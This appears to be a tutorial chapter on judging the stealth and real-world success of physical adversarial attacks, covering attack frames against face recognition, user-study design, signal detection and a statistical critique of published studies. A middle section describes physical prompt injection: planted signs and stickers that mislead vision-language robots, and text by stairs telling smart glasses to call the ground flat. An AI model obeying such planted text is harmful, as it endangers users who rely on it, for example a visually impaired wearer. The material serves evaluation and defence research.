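At the checkpoint with a list of banned people, cameras search the whole area for faces on the list, while guards patrol and watch the entrances. Gilmer and colleagues assume that the guards don't know every banned face. The guards are trained to make sure everyone's face is visible and to watch for suspicious behaviour. The disguised attacker therefore has to look like a real person with a mostly uncovered face, but doesn't have to look like anyone in particular. If the attack works, the system finds no match, so the guards have no photograph to check.

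An attacker who must pass as a named employee has a harder task. Face recognition makes mistakes, so the operator may tell the guard to compare the person at the gate with the photograph the system matched. If printed frames have fooled the system, that photograph shows somebody else. The woman whom the system sometimes identified as Colin Powell in the 2016 trials would be very unlikely to get past a guard who compared the two faces. If the guard doesn't compare them, she only has to look like an ordinary person in glasses. Whether the frames are a threat can therefore depend on the guard's instructions.

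The altered licence plate has two possible observers, a police officer who stops the car and a person who reviews the traffic camera's picture. If the software misreads the plate and the ticket goes to the wrong driver, that driver can challenge it in court, and someone will look at the picture. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a misreading would only guarantee human review.

That conclusion depends on how the authority handles errors. An authority that dropped every ticket without a matching car might never look at the picture. But where people do review the pictures, the attack fails, because the driver kept the plate readable to satisfy the police officer and the reviewer can read it too.

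### Seeing, suspecting and stopping

Calling an attack "stealthy" can mean that nobody sees anything odd, that nobody suspects an attack, or that nobody intervenes in time. People watching a pirated boxing match see the large border around the picture and know why it is there, but they don't report it. A colleague may find the printed frames ugly and think only that the wearer has strange taste. A reviewer who recognises an intruder in a recording the next morning understands the attack, but too late to keep the intruder out.

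For an observer who has to go through all three steps, the chance of an intervention is

P(intervention) = P(sees something odd) × P(suspects an attack, given that) × P(intervenes in time, given both).

Suppose a guard finds the frames odd half the time, suspects a trick in a quarter of those cases, and, when suspicious, stops the wearer in time in four-fifths of cases. The chance that the guard stops the wearer in time is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.10. Measuring only whether the guard finds the frames odd would give 0.5, which is five times as high.

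Routine checks are not in this formula. A guard who asks everyone to take off their glasses stops the attack without noticing anything.

### The chance of getting through

The attacker at a staffed checkpoint has to fool the model and also avoid an intervention:

P(success) = P(model fooled) × P(no intervention, given that the model is fooled).

If the frames fool the model 80% of the time and the guard intervenes in 10% of those cases, the attacker succeeds 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time.

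The second factor must be measured on the cases in which the model was fooled, because the frames that work best may also look the strangest. Suppose an attacker chooses at random between two pairs of frames. The bold pair always fools the model, but the guard stops half the people who wear it. The plain pair fools the model 20% of the time, and the guard never stops anyone for wearing it. On average, the frames fool the model 60% of the time and get past the guard 75% of the time. Multiplying these averages gives a success rate of 45%, but the true rate is 35%, the average of 50% for the bold pair and 20% for the plain one.

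Longer visits give people more chances to notice. If the wearer gets past the camera once and then encounters guards ten times, each with an independent 10% chance of intervention, the chance of no intervention is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the overall success rate falls to 28%. But the ten looks are unlikely to be independent, since the guards see the same frames on the same face each time. The table shows how much this matters when the average chance of intervention at the first look is held at 10%.

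| Assumption | Escapes ten looks | Fools the model and escapes ten looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every look is independent, with a 10% chance of an intervention | 35% | 28% |
| Half of all frames never cause an intervention, and the other half cause one at 20% of looks | 55% | 44% |
| Every later look has the same result as the first | 90% | 72% |

Evidence suggests that some objects escape notice more reliably than others. When Sharif and colleagues asked people which eyeglass designs were real, most people judged some of the attack designs real, but few were convinced by others. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports altered photographs that swayed separate groups of people in the same way. A guard who has accepted someone once may also look less carefully the next time. But a suspicious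 guard can warn the others, which works against the attacker. A threat model should therefore specify how many different people look, how often, and whether they talk to each other, rather than raise a single figure to the tenth power.

### A detector as an observer

An automated detector checks every image and doesn't get tired. But an attacker who has a copy of it can test attacks on it in private, which is harder to do with a guard.

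Sharif and colleagues trained a detector that made no mistakes on its own test set, but that set contained a fixed collection of attacks. An attacker who responded to the trained detector and took it into account succeeded about as often as when there was no detector.

However, the frames that fooled the detector were more conspicuous, which might help a guard but would make no difference at an unstaffed entrance. Suppose the detector leaves the chance of fooling the machine at 80%, but the odder frames raise the guard's chance of intervening from 10% to 15%. The attacker's success rate then falls from 72% to 68%. An evaluation that reported only the success rate against the machine would not show this benefit.

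### How perturbations affect the people who look

People may fail to notice a perturbation and still be affected by it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with 38 people. They designed perturbations against ten networks at once, and added a layer to each network to imitate how the eye blurs things away from the centre of vision. In the main test, a perturbation could change each pixel by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. People could see a change of this size on the screen, but a cat generally still looked like a cat to someone with unlimited time.

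Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. The participant then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on clean ones. To check whether the added noise alone caused this, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it. This left the amount of noise almost the same but broke the match between the perturbation and the picture, and people made fewer mistakes.

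Another test used slightly larger perturbations, with changes of up to 40, and gave participants two wrong answers to choose from. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered to make networks label it "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted answer more often than chance.

Veerabadran and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, also report an experiment in which people saw the images briefly. Its design and group sizes match those of the 2018 study, so it probably reuses the same data rather than replicating the result. Their experiments with unlimited viewing time are new. When 50 people had to tell cats from dogs, they were wrong 13.5% of the time with the attacking perturbation and 8.9% of the time with the flipped one. The researchers accept that the perturbation may simply have hidden important parts of the animals.

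Three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, therefore used a task in which obscured details could not decide the answer so easily. Participants saw two altered copies of one photograph for as long as they wanted and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. They chose the same copy as the networks slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2. With changes that small, people in one of the experiments made the intended choice 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to design the perturbations.

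These effects are real, but too small for an attacker to learn much from them about a guard. When participants had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors, even with changes of up to 16. A slight preference between two pictures of an omelette doesn't mean anyone would mistake an omelette for a cat, or that a guard would mistake an intruder for an employee.

Researchers also disagree about how far people share a network's mistakes. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could reliably anticipate the wrong labels that machines gave to many kinds of picture, and suggests that people might help defend against such attacks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that the agreement was weak and varied widely between people and between pictures. It fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for details such as the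 choice of pictures and answer options. Any agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour, so an operator shouldn't count on guards to guess how a machine has labelled an object.

Perturbations from adversarially trained networks can have much larger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people pictures for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories of animal. Perturbations from an ordinary network hardly affected their answers, but perturbations of the same L2 norm from an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of them. When the researchers targeted a specific new category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Longer viewing times, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

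A model is arguably right to give an altered picture a new label if people would now give it that label too, as with the handwritten 8 that came to look like a 3. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) raises this problem for common attacks on small photographs, because many of the altered photographs also fool people.

A network with adversarial training is an imperfect substitute for a human observer. Gaziv and colleagues found that people needed a change about twice as large as the network did to be equally affected. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which draws on people's untimed judgements of 1,008 images, rejects the general inference that robustness implies human-like judgement. All of these experiments used pictures on a screen, whereas a guard sees a moving person and can ask a question.

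### Text that people can see

An attacker can also mislead a model with something that everyone can see. Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, tend to give great weight to words in a picture. In a typographic attack, the attacker puts misleading words in the scene, such as a wrong label on an object. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, cite a test of 99 models in which handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. They also cite an attack with misleading signs that succeeded in more than 87% of real-world trials against robots that navigate with such models.

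People see the words but may not suspect an attack, because signs and labels are everywhere. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes SceneTAP, a system that matches the wording, font and position of the text to the scene. The text still misleads models after it is printed and photographed. The attacker is limited here by what people will accept as an ordinary sign, and the size of the change hardly matters.

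The effect also persists across settings. In *Extended to Reality* (2026), a person placed objects with misleading text in an office, a home and a suburban neighbourhood. The text misled GPT-4o-mini in 55.8% of trials and Gemini-2.0-Flash in 52.3%, with the lowest average rate outdoors. Both models are much weaker than the leading ones of 2026, so these figures may not hold for newer systems.

Iranmanesh and Liu show why the timing of an intervention matters. Their simulated household robot had to find an object and carry it somewhere, and the attacker left stickers printed with the object's name around the home. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 episodes, and the robot often delivered the wrong object. The robot stores what it has recognised in a map, so the false label remained after the sticker was out of view. Someone who noticed the sticker and removed it a minute later would therefore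 not have stopped the attack.

That success rate applies to a modified robot. Its original object detector wasn't vulnerable to written words, so the researchers added a vision-language model that could overrule it. They also used only 59 of 1,199 available episodes, because the robot often failed without any attack and they wanted failures they could attribute to the stickers.

With smart glasses, the main observer is also the victim. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, consider a visually impaired wearer who asks whether the way ahead is safe. Near some stairs, an attacker has put up text instructing the glasses' model to describe the ground as flat. The wearer can't read the text. A sighted passer-by can, but may not realise that anybody's glasses are processing it. The attacker doesn't touch the device or know the exact question, but can guess what people are likely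 to ask near stairs.

Li and colleagues also tried text in a language the wearer doesn't understand and fluorescent text that is hard for people to notice. The wearer sees the foreign text but has no reason to suspect it, and may not see the fluorescent text at all. Across 12 models and photographs from more than 200 real places, the attacks' highest success rates were 96% in simulation and 60% in the real world.

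One of their defences uses an automated filter to notice attacks. The filter scores how likely the text in each picture is to be malicious and hides the most suspicious parts before the picture reaches the model. This lowered the attacks' success rate on their photographs while leaving the glasses useful for ordinary tasks. Unlike the passer-by, the filter can intervene before the model answers. But an attacker who can test different wordings against it has the same advantage as the attacker who practised against the eyeglass detector.

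## Measuring with a user study whether people notice

The 10% chance that a guard at the staffed checkpoint stops someone wearing printed frames was an assumption. Measuring it requires a user study, an experiment in which people look at attacked and ordinary items while a researcher records their reactions.

### From the observer to the question

Participants in a user study should see what the observer in the threat model would see. The guard sees a person wearing printed adversarial eyeglass frames for a few seconds and has no picture of the same face without them. The study should therefore measure whether guards stop people in these frames more often than people in ordinary glasses.

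Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, study cold patches that people wear to hide from infrared pedestrian detectors. They define stealthiness as concealment from people who have no infrared sensor. A user study of this stealthiness has to show participants the patches in ordinary light. Showing them thermal images, where the patches appear as dark shapes on clothes, would test what a different observer notices, such as an operator watching the thermal camera's screen.

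The observer also determines the task.

| Task | What participants do | Observer it suits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real or fake | Judge items one at a time | Someone who has no original but has a reason to check |
| Paired comparison | See the altered and unaltered versions together and pick the altered one | Someone who has the original |
| Rating | Score each item, for example from 1 to 5 for naturalness | None in particular, but it helps to rank designs |
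| Unprompted noticing | Do some other job while the researcher records whether they mention the item or act on it | A guard or passer-by who doesn't expect an attack |

Participants should see ordinary items as well as attacked ones, to show how often people object when nothing is wrong. The ordinary items need the same processing as the attacked ones. If the attack frames are glossy paper on plastic, the ordinary frames should be too, or participants may be detecting only the paper. A few obvious attacks show whether participants are paying attention, as the bursts of noise did in the experiment by Sen and colleagues.

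Security guards would be the best participants for the checkpoint. People from a crowdsourcing website are cheaper and may be reasonable substitutes for passers-by, but they lack a guard's training and have less reason to care. Participants should also have the same viewing time as the observer.

The analysis should treat the participant, rather than the single judgement, as the unit, because thirty judgements from one person carry less information about people in general than one judgement from each of thirty people. Suppose one person calls 90% of ordinary frames and 80% of attack frames real, while a stricter person calls 50% and 35% real. Their differences are 10 and 15 percentage points. The researcher averages these differences over all participants and uses their spread to estimate the average's uncertainty.

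If the researcher hid the study's purpose, they should explain it to participants afterwards. This debriefing is also the time to ask what participants noticed and whether they had guessed the purpose, because anyone who guessed it early was no longer an unsuspecting observer.

### The eyeglass study

Sharif and colleagues ran an online real-or-fake study for their 2019 paper. They recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific, a crowdsourcing service. Participants were 18 to 73 years old, with a median age of 29, and earned $1.50 for a task that took three minutes on average. The researchers told participants that they were developing an algorithm for designing eyeglass patterns, and did not mention face recognition or an attack.

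Each participant saw 15 real designs and 15 attack designs in random order and labelled each one as real or algorithmically generated. The real designs came from the collection used to train the generator. All the designs were shown as flat pictures of frames with the same shape and differed only in colouring, so even real ones could look artificial. Sharif and colleagues therefore counted attack designs as inconspicuous if participants labelled them real about as often as the real designs, with no statistically significant difference.

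| Designs | Share of the time people called them real |
| --- | --- |
| Real designs | 61% |
| Generator, all attacks | 47% |
| Generator, digital attacks | 49% |
| Generator, designs for the printed trials | 45% |
| 2016 method, digital attacks | 31% |
| 2016 method with a limit on the change, digital attacks | 30% |
| 2016 method, designs for the printed trials | 34% |

The paper compares sets of designs by their odds ratios. People called real designs real 61% of the time, which gives odds of 0.61 / 0.39 ≈ 1.56, and called the generator's designs real 47% of the time, which gives odds of 0.47 / 0.53 ≈ 0.89. The ratio of these odds is about 1.76. The paper reports 1.71, presumably because it used unrounded percentages. It also describes real designs as 1.71 times "as likely" to be called real, which overstates the difference, since 61% is only 1.3 times 47%.

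Sharif and colleagues tested each difference with a chi-squared test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two sets really had the same rate. They also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so each comparison needs stronger evidence. With seven comparisons, for example, the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05 / 7 ≈ 0.007.

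By the paper's criterion, the generator's designs as a group were not inconspicuous, because they differed significantly from the real ones (p < 0.01). They were still much less conspicuous than the 2016 method's designs, for both digital and printed attacks. The four-point difference between the generator's designs for digital attacks and those for printing was not significant (p = 0.26).

People were less likely to rate frames as real when the attack had more objectives. They rated as real 43% of the designs that also had to fool the attack detector, compared with 49% of the generator's digital designs overall (p = 0.02). Among the designs for dodging, they rated as real 52% of those made for one wearer and 38% of those meant to work for many people (p < 0.01).

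The test seems to treat each judgement as if it came from a different person, although every participant made 30. The 14-point gap between real and generated designs is based on several thousand judgements and would probably still be significant under a stricter analysis. The result with a p-value of 0.02 is less certain.

An attacker needs only one convincing pair of eyeglass frames, so averages may understate the danger. Sharif and colleagues found that people called the best 26% of the generator's digital designs real more than 60% of the time, about as often as the better half of the real designs. The best 14% of the designs for printing reached the same level. The paper's first version, *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), reported an earlier study with 353 people, in which the corresponding shares were 30% and 10%.

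These shares are probably too high, because the same judgements were used to select the best designs and to score them. If ten people judge each design, and every design has the same 47% chance of passing as real with each person, luck alone would give about 13% of the designs seven or more votes out of ten. The same luck affects the real designs, so it doesn't explain the whole comparison. But an attacker who picked the top-scoring designs should expect them to do worse with new judges, and a researcher should retest them before calling them inconspicuous.

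The study measured whether a coloured pattern on a standard frame looks like a real design, not whether a guard would notice someone wearing it. Participants never saw the frames on a face, and they looked at each one for about six seconds with nothing else to do. A guard might overlook a strange pattern while checking a badge, or might notice the paper on the plastic. A guard would also hardly ask whether the design was real, and someone can believe that a computer designed a pair of glasses without finding it suspicious to wear them.

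### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Researchers often report only the hit rate, the share of attacked items that people flag. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) present M-Attack-V2, an attack that alters photographs so that vision-language models mistake them for a different scene. They showed people 25 altered and 25 unaltered images in random order and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean". People flagged 42% of the altered images when each pixel value could change by up to 16 out of 255. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that participants did not flag the other 58% even though they knew to look for perturbations.

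To interpret a hit rate, researchers also need the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean images that people flag by mistake. If people flag 42% of the perturbed images and 42% of the clean ones, they are guessing.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that every item gives the viewer some impression of oddness and that the viewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. The impressions from ordinary items follow a bell curve, and those from attacked items follow a second curve of the same width, shifted towards greater oddness. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

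d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the values below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.42) is about −0.20. In the table, the hit rate stays at 42% and the false-alarm rate varies.

| False-alarm rate | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 42% | −0.20 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.84 | 0.64 |
| 2% | −2.05 | 1.85 |

The last row is the actual result, because participants correctly identified 98% of the clean images. In theory, a viewer asked which of two side-by-side images had been altered would be right about 90% of the time with a d′ of 1.85, about 67% with a d′ of 0.64, and 50% with a d′ of 0.

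The participants could therefore tell the two kinds of image apart fairly well but were reluctant to flag anything. They flagged about 11 of the 50 images on average, and roughly 95% of those flags were correct. If they had accepted false alarms on 20% of the clean images, the same sensitivity would have given a hit rate of about 84%. The 58% that passed therefore partly reflects the participants' caution.

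Zhao and colleagues also tested a version with changes of up to 8. People flagged 27.4% of those images and 6.9% of the clean ones, so d′ falls to about 0.88. The drop in d′ is better evidence than the drop in the hit rate that smaller changes are harder to see, because the hit rate could also have fallen if participants were more cautious about flagging images.

The same calculation reverses the comparison between the eyeglasses and the altered photographs. Counting "algorithmically generated" as a flag, people in the eyeglass study flagged 53% of the generator's designs and 39% of the real ones, for a d′ of about 0.35. For the digital designs from the 2016 method, d′ is about 0.78. People flagged the generator's frames more often than the altered photographs, so the hit rates alone would suggest that the frames were easier to spot, but people were much worse at telling them from ordinary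 items. The tasks differ too much for a strict ranking.

A d′ calculated from averages is approximate because it ignores differences between people, so it is better to calculate d′ for each participant and then average. This fails when a participant has no false alarms, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of clean images, so that no false alarms among 25 clean images becomes 0.5 / 26, or about 1.9%. d′ is also unstable when the false-alarm rate is very low. If the true rate in the M-Attack-V2 study were 4% rather than 2%, d′ would be 1.55 instead of 1.85. Showing more clean images would make the estimate more stable.

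### Comparing one attack with another

Some studies show participants only attacked items to find out which attack looks better. In a second test by Zhao and colleagues, ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks. They were told that exactly half of the images were perturbed, although all 40 were, and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. They selected 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 30% from the original M-Attack and 32% from M-Attack-V2.

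These four percentages have to average 50% because everyone had to select half of the images. They rank the attacks, but they are weak evidence of how often people would notice any of the attacks on their own. Because participants selected so many of the AnyAttack images, the other three attacks could average only about 39%. If the researchers had removed AnyAttack and asked for 15 of the remaining 30 images, that average would have been 50% with the same pictures.

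*Adversarial Camouflage* describes AdvCam, a method that disguises a large perturbation as something natural, such as stains on a road sign. In its study, 130 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made 1,953 judgements of whether a single picture was "natural and realistic". They judged AdvCam's pictures natural 80.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for PGD, which makes small changes to many pixels, and 19.0% for AdvPatch, which adds an obtrusive patch.

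AdvPatch did the job of a clumsy attack here, since the low score shows that the participants were looking. The comparison between AdvCam and PGD is much closer. If the judgements divide equally, there are 651 for each attack. If they are also independent, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance from one study to another, is

√(0.807 × 0.193 / 651 + 0.773 × 0.227 / 651) ≈ 0.0226, or 2.26 percentage points.

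AdvCam's lead of 3.4 points is about 1.5 standard errors of the difference between the two rates. The usual threshold for statistical significance is about two, so the result does not show that AdvCam is stealthier than PGD. The paper gives a margin of ±1.53 points for each rate. If these margins are standard errors, the lead is about 1.6 standard errors of the difference, which is still below the threshold.

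The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +8 points. This supports a more modest claim, which the paper makes in its text, that AdvCam's pictures look roughly as natural as PGD's even though AdvCam has no limit on the size of the change. A researcher would need about 2,250 judgements for each attack to have an 80% chance of confirming a true difference of 3.4 points.

Assuming that the judgements are independent could overstate or understate the uncertainty in the result. Each person made about 15 judgements. If some people call nearly everything natural, they raise the scores of all the attacks, and this effect partly cancels out when the researcher compares attacks within each person. But each AdvCam picture received only about five judgements on average, and a few unusually good or bad pictures could have moved the result. A proper analysis would account for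 differences between pictures as well as between people.

The larger problem is that participants saw only attacked pictures, so there is no baseline for judging whether 80.7% is high. If people call 82% of ordinary photographs from the same collection natural, they can barely tell AdvCam's pictures from ordinary ones, with a d′ of about 0.05. If they call 98% of ordinary photographs natural, d′ is about 1.2, and many of AdvCam's pictures look unnatural to them.

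The researchers tested people only on pictures that had fooled the network. Other researchers should do the same, because an attacker gains nothing from a natural-looking picture that doesn't fool the network. But the attacks had succeeded on different numbers of the 150 original photographs (132 for PGD, 122 for AdvCam and 101 for AdvPatch), so people judged somewhat different sets of photographs for each attack. The comparison would have been fairer if it had included only the photographs on which all three attacks had succeeded.

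The result also applies only to digital pictures, because the participants did not rate the printed objects. PGD scored 77.3% with changes of up to 16 per pixel value. When the researchers printed a pattern meant to be recognized as a street sign on camera, PGD needed changes of up to 128 to succeed, and the pattern was much more obvious. In a user study of a physical attack, participants need to rate the version that works after printing.

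*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) tested an "invisible" patch with the opposite design, in which people always had an original for comparison. The patch in the main experiments covers 14% of the picture, but the attack chooses its position and colours so that the changes are hard to see. The 28 participants all had a background in machine learning, and 82% of them were familiar with adversarial examples. Each saw 20 pairs of pictures, with one altered picture in every pair, and could answer that the left picture, the right one, both or neither looked adversarial. They detected the new patch 4.2% of the time and a patch from a standard method 94.5% of the time.

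Each person judged ten pairs per attack, so these rates correspond to about 12 and 265 correct answers out of 280. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The 94.5% rate also shows that the participants understood the task and were looking carefully. Experts who can see the original are hard to fool, so the result is good evidence that the change is difficult to see.

The result is weaker evidence that the change is invisible. The option "both look clean" let people avoid guessing, and anyone who always chose it would have a detection rate of zero. If participants had to choose left or right, those who saw nothing would average 50%, and even a faint impression might raise their score. The obvious patches may also have taught people what a patch looks like and made the subtle ones seem clean by contrast. Showing each attack to a separate group would test this. Including pairs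 of two clean pictures would show how often people imagine a difference.

A sample of 28 experts is also small and unusual. Knowing about adversarial examples probably helps people spot them, so a low detection rate among experts suggests a low rate among the public. We could infer much less from a high rate among experts, because a guard may not know what an adversarial patch looks like.

Hu and colleagues used five-point ratings from 20 volunteers to evaluate their infrared patches. A mean from so few people is imprecise: if individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the 95% interval extends about half a point in each direction. The mean also doesn't show how many people found the item very strange, which matters most. An average of 4 could come from 20 people who all answered 4, or from 15 who answered 5 and five who answered 1. In the second case, a quarter of the people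 found the item very strange, and a guard might react the same way. Studies that use ratings should therefore report the whole distribution and ask participants what they would do if they saw the item.

### Warned participants and rare attacks

Every one of these studies with a known mix of items made attacks far more common than they would be at an entrance.

| Study | Share of items with an attack | What participants had to do |
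| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharif and colleagues | Half | Decide whether a person or an algorithm designed the frames |
| *Adversarial Camouflage* | All | Decide whether a picture looked natural |
| Dutta and Zhang | One picture in every pair | Find the adversarial picture |
| Zhao and colleagues, first test | Half | Find the perturbed images |
| Zhao and colleagues, second test | All | Select the half that looked most perturbed |

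Suppose a guard sees 10,000 visitors a day, one of them an attacker, and flags people at the rates from the first test by Zhao and colleagues. The guard would catch the attacker 42% of the time but would also stop about 200 innocent visitors a day, so only about one alarm in 480 would be real. Few employers would tolerate this, and the guard would soon learn to ignore slight oddities.

A less suspicious guard also catches fewer attackers. If the guard could stop only one innocent visitor in 1,000, the same d′ of 1.85 would give a hit rate of about 11%. This calculation assumes that the guard looks as carefully as the participants did, but sensitivity might also fall after weeks without an attack, which a session of 50 images can't measure. A study in which half the items contain attacks is therefore likely to overestimate the hit rate at a real entrance.

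Warning participants has a similar effect, because it tells them that something is wrong and often what to look for. If even warned people fail to find an attack, that suggests it is hard to notice, but their finding it is weak evidence that people with no reason to look would notice it too. The cover story in the eyeglass study did not mention attacks, but it still directed everyone's attention to the one thing the attacker had changed.

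To find out whether a guard notices printed frames, a researcher could ask participants to do a guard's ordinary job, such as comparing visitors' faces with their badges at a mock entrance. One visitor would wear the attack frames for half of the participants and equally bold ordinary glasses for the other half. The researcher would first record whether the participant stops the visitor, then ask whether anything seemed unusual, and only afterwards ask about the glasses. The answers would show whether a participant who let the visitor through saw nothing odd, saw something odd but didn't suspect an attack, or suspected an attack but didn't act.

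This design needs many participants because each person can take part only once. After the questions about the glasses, they are no longer unsuspecting. If guards stop 10% of people in attack frames and 3% of people in ordinary glasses, a researcher needs about 190 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller study can easily miss it. If none of 20 participants stops the visitor, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true rate is still 14%. If none of 100 does, the limit is 3%.

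Whether a limit of 3% is low enough depends on how many people will see the attack. It would be strong evidence that a single guard at a gate won't notice the frames, but many more people see stickers on a stop sign. To test the stickers, a researcher could have people drive past the sign in a simulator among dozens of ordinary signs, then ask what they remember and whether they would report it. Stopping at the sign would not show that a driver missed the stickers, because a driver can see them and still obey the sign. Suppose 2,000 drivers pass the real sign every day and each independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report on the first day is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, but a simulator study with 100 drivers would most likely record no reports.

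## Judging whether a physical trial shows an attack that works

A user study estimates how often a guard would stop someone in printed frames. The attacker at the staffed checkpoint also has to fool the camera. Researchers test this with a physical trial, in which they film the real object and run the model on the recording. Success rates from these trials are hard to interpret because researchers count different things. A reader can check a trial by asking, in this order:

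1. How often does the model make the same error without an attack (the control condition)?
2. What counts as one success: a video frame, an attempt or a whole visit?
3. Which angles, distances, lighting, people and models did the trial cover?
4. Which attempts did the researchers leave out of the average?
5. Does the error change what the whole system does, such as opening a gate or stopping a car?

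### Three people in printed glasses

For their 2019 paper, Sharif and colleagues filmed three members of their own team indoors. Each wearer tried dodging and impersonation against four networks, for 12 attacks of each kind. For every attack, the team sampled 48 patterns from the generator and printed the one that had worked best in digital tests. The wearer then moved their head in front of the camera, and the researchers ran the network on every third frame, about 75 frames per attack. They repeated the trials with the 2016 method.

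On average, the networks failed to recognise the wearer in 97% of frames with the generator's glasses and 67% with the older ones. For impersonation, the paper reports 70% with the generator's glasses and 31% with the older ones, although the 12 individual results for the generator average 68%. The table splits these averages by wearer.

| Wearer | Dodging, generator | Dodging, 2016 method | Impersonation, generator | Impersonation, 2016 method |
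| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 95% | 9% | 69% | 0% |
| Second | 99% | 96% | 70% | 50% |
| Third | 99% | 95% | 64% | 43% |

Nearly all of the 30-point gap in dodging comes from the first wearer, for whom the 2016 method almost always failed. The other two already dodged in about 95% of frames with the 2016 glasses. The paper reports a significant difference (p = 0.03), but its test appears to treat the 12 pairs of results as independent, although they come from only three people. The advantage in impersonation is more consistent, because all three wearers did better with the generator.

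### How often ordinary glasses fool the network

Harmless frames fooled the larger VGG network 26.87% of the time before the team retrained it, so a test with attack frames alone would have credited the attack with errors that ordinary glasses also cause. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, a framework for testing printed patches, subtract these errors and call the result the attack gain:

attack gain = error rate with the attack − error rate without it.

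After retraining, the dodging rate with harmless glasses was 5% on this network but 22% on the larger OpenFace network, which also misidentified about 14% of ordinary test photographs. The generator's glasses dodged OpenFace in 99% of video frames, about 77 points more than harmless glasses. The first wearer's 2016 glasses dodged it in 36%, a gain of only 14 points.

These gains are approximate because the control was digital. A computer placed the harmless frames on test photographs, and the paper reports no trial of anyone wearing a printed harmless pair. The 22% therefore doesn't include errors from glare on the glossy paper or from the wearer's head movements. A better control would film the same person in the same session, wearing the same plastic frames with an ordinary pattern printed on the same paper. This control matters less for impersonation, because harmless frames made people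 pass for a randomly chosen target in about 1% of digital attempts or fewer.

### When a frame counts as a success

Sharif and colleagues counted an impersonation frame as a success if the target was the network's top answer, however low its probability. A secure entrance would probably also require a minimum probability. The researchers worked out suitable thresholds for their networks, between 0.55 and 0.92, and reported how many frames exceeded them.

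The stricter count reduces some success rates to zero. One man passed for the actor Milla Jovovich in 88% of frames, but none of those frames was above the threshold. Over all 12 impersonations, the average success rate falls from 68% of frames to 37%, and four impersonations have no frames above the threshold. One of these four is an impersonation of Daniel Radcliffe that the paper counts as successful although it worked in only 3% of frames.

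### Pose, light and unfamiliar networks

The researchers measured the effect of head pose with a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For the VGG networks, the part that concerns yaw, the turn of the head to the left or right, is

log(odds) = constant − 0.06 × degrees of yaw + terms for the other conditions.

If everything else stays the same, each additional degree therefore multiplies the odds by e^(−0.06) ≈ 0.94. Over ten degrees, the odds fall from 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 to 9 × 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 4.85, so the probability falls from 90% to 4.85 / 5.85, or about 83%.

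Odds are easy to mistake for rates. Multiplying the 90% success rate by 0.94¹⁰ would wrongly give 48%, because the factor of 0.94 applies to the odds, and its effect on the rate depends on the starting rate. The paper makes this mistake when it calls an attacker at ten degrees "about 0.53 times less likely to succeed", and Bauer's slides also apply the factor to the success rate.

| Success rate facing the camera | Success rate at ten degrees of yaw |
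| --- | --- |
| 99% | 98% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 10% | 6% |

Ten degrees may be at the edge of the data. The wearers' heads covered about 17 degrees of yaw on average, and if that is the full sweep from side to side, they turned only eight or nine degrees each way. The regression provides little evidence about a camera high on a wall or far to one side.

The light experiment used new eyeglass frames and 40 video frames per attack. Dodging succeeded in 96% of video frames on average and impersonation in 61%, both close to the results under fixed light. But the success rates of individual impersonations changed a lot. Against the smaller OpenFace network, the third wearer had passed for another team member in 98% of video frames under fixed light, but did so in only 38% in this experiment. Because the patterns on the eyeglasses were new, the light may not be the only reason.

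The main evidence that attackers need to plan for changes in light is that the first wearer's dodging success rate fell from 88% to 40%. Bauer's slides summarise this as a 50% loss of success without mentioning that it comes from one person.

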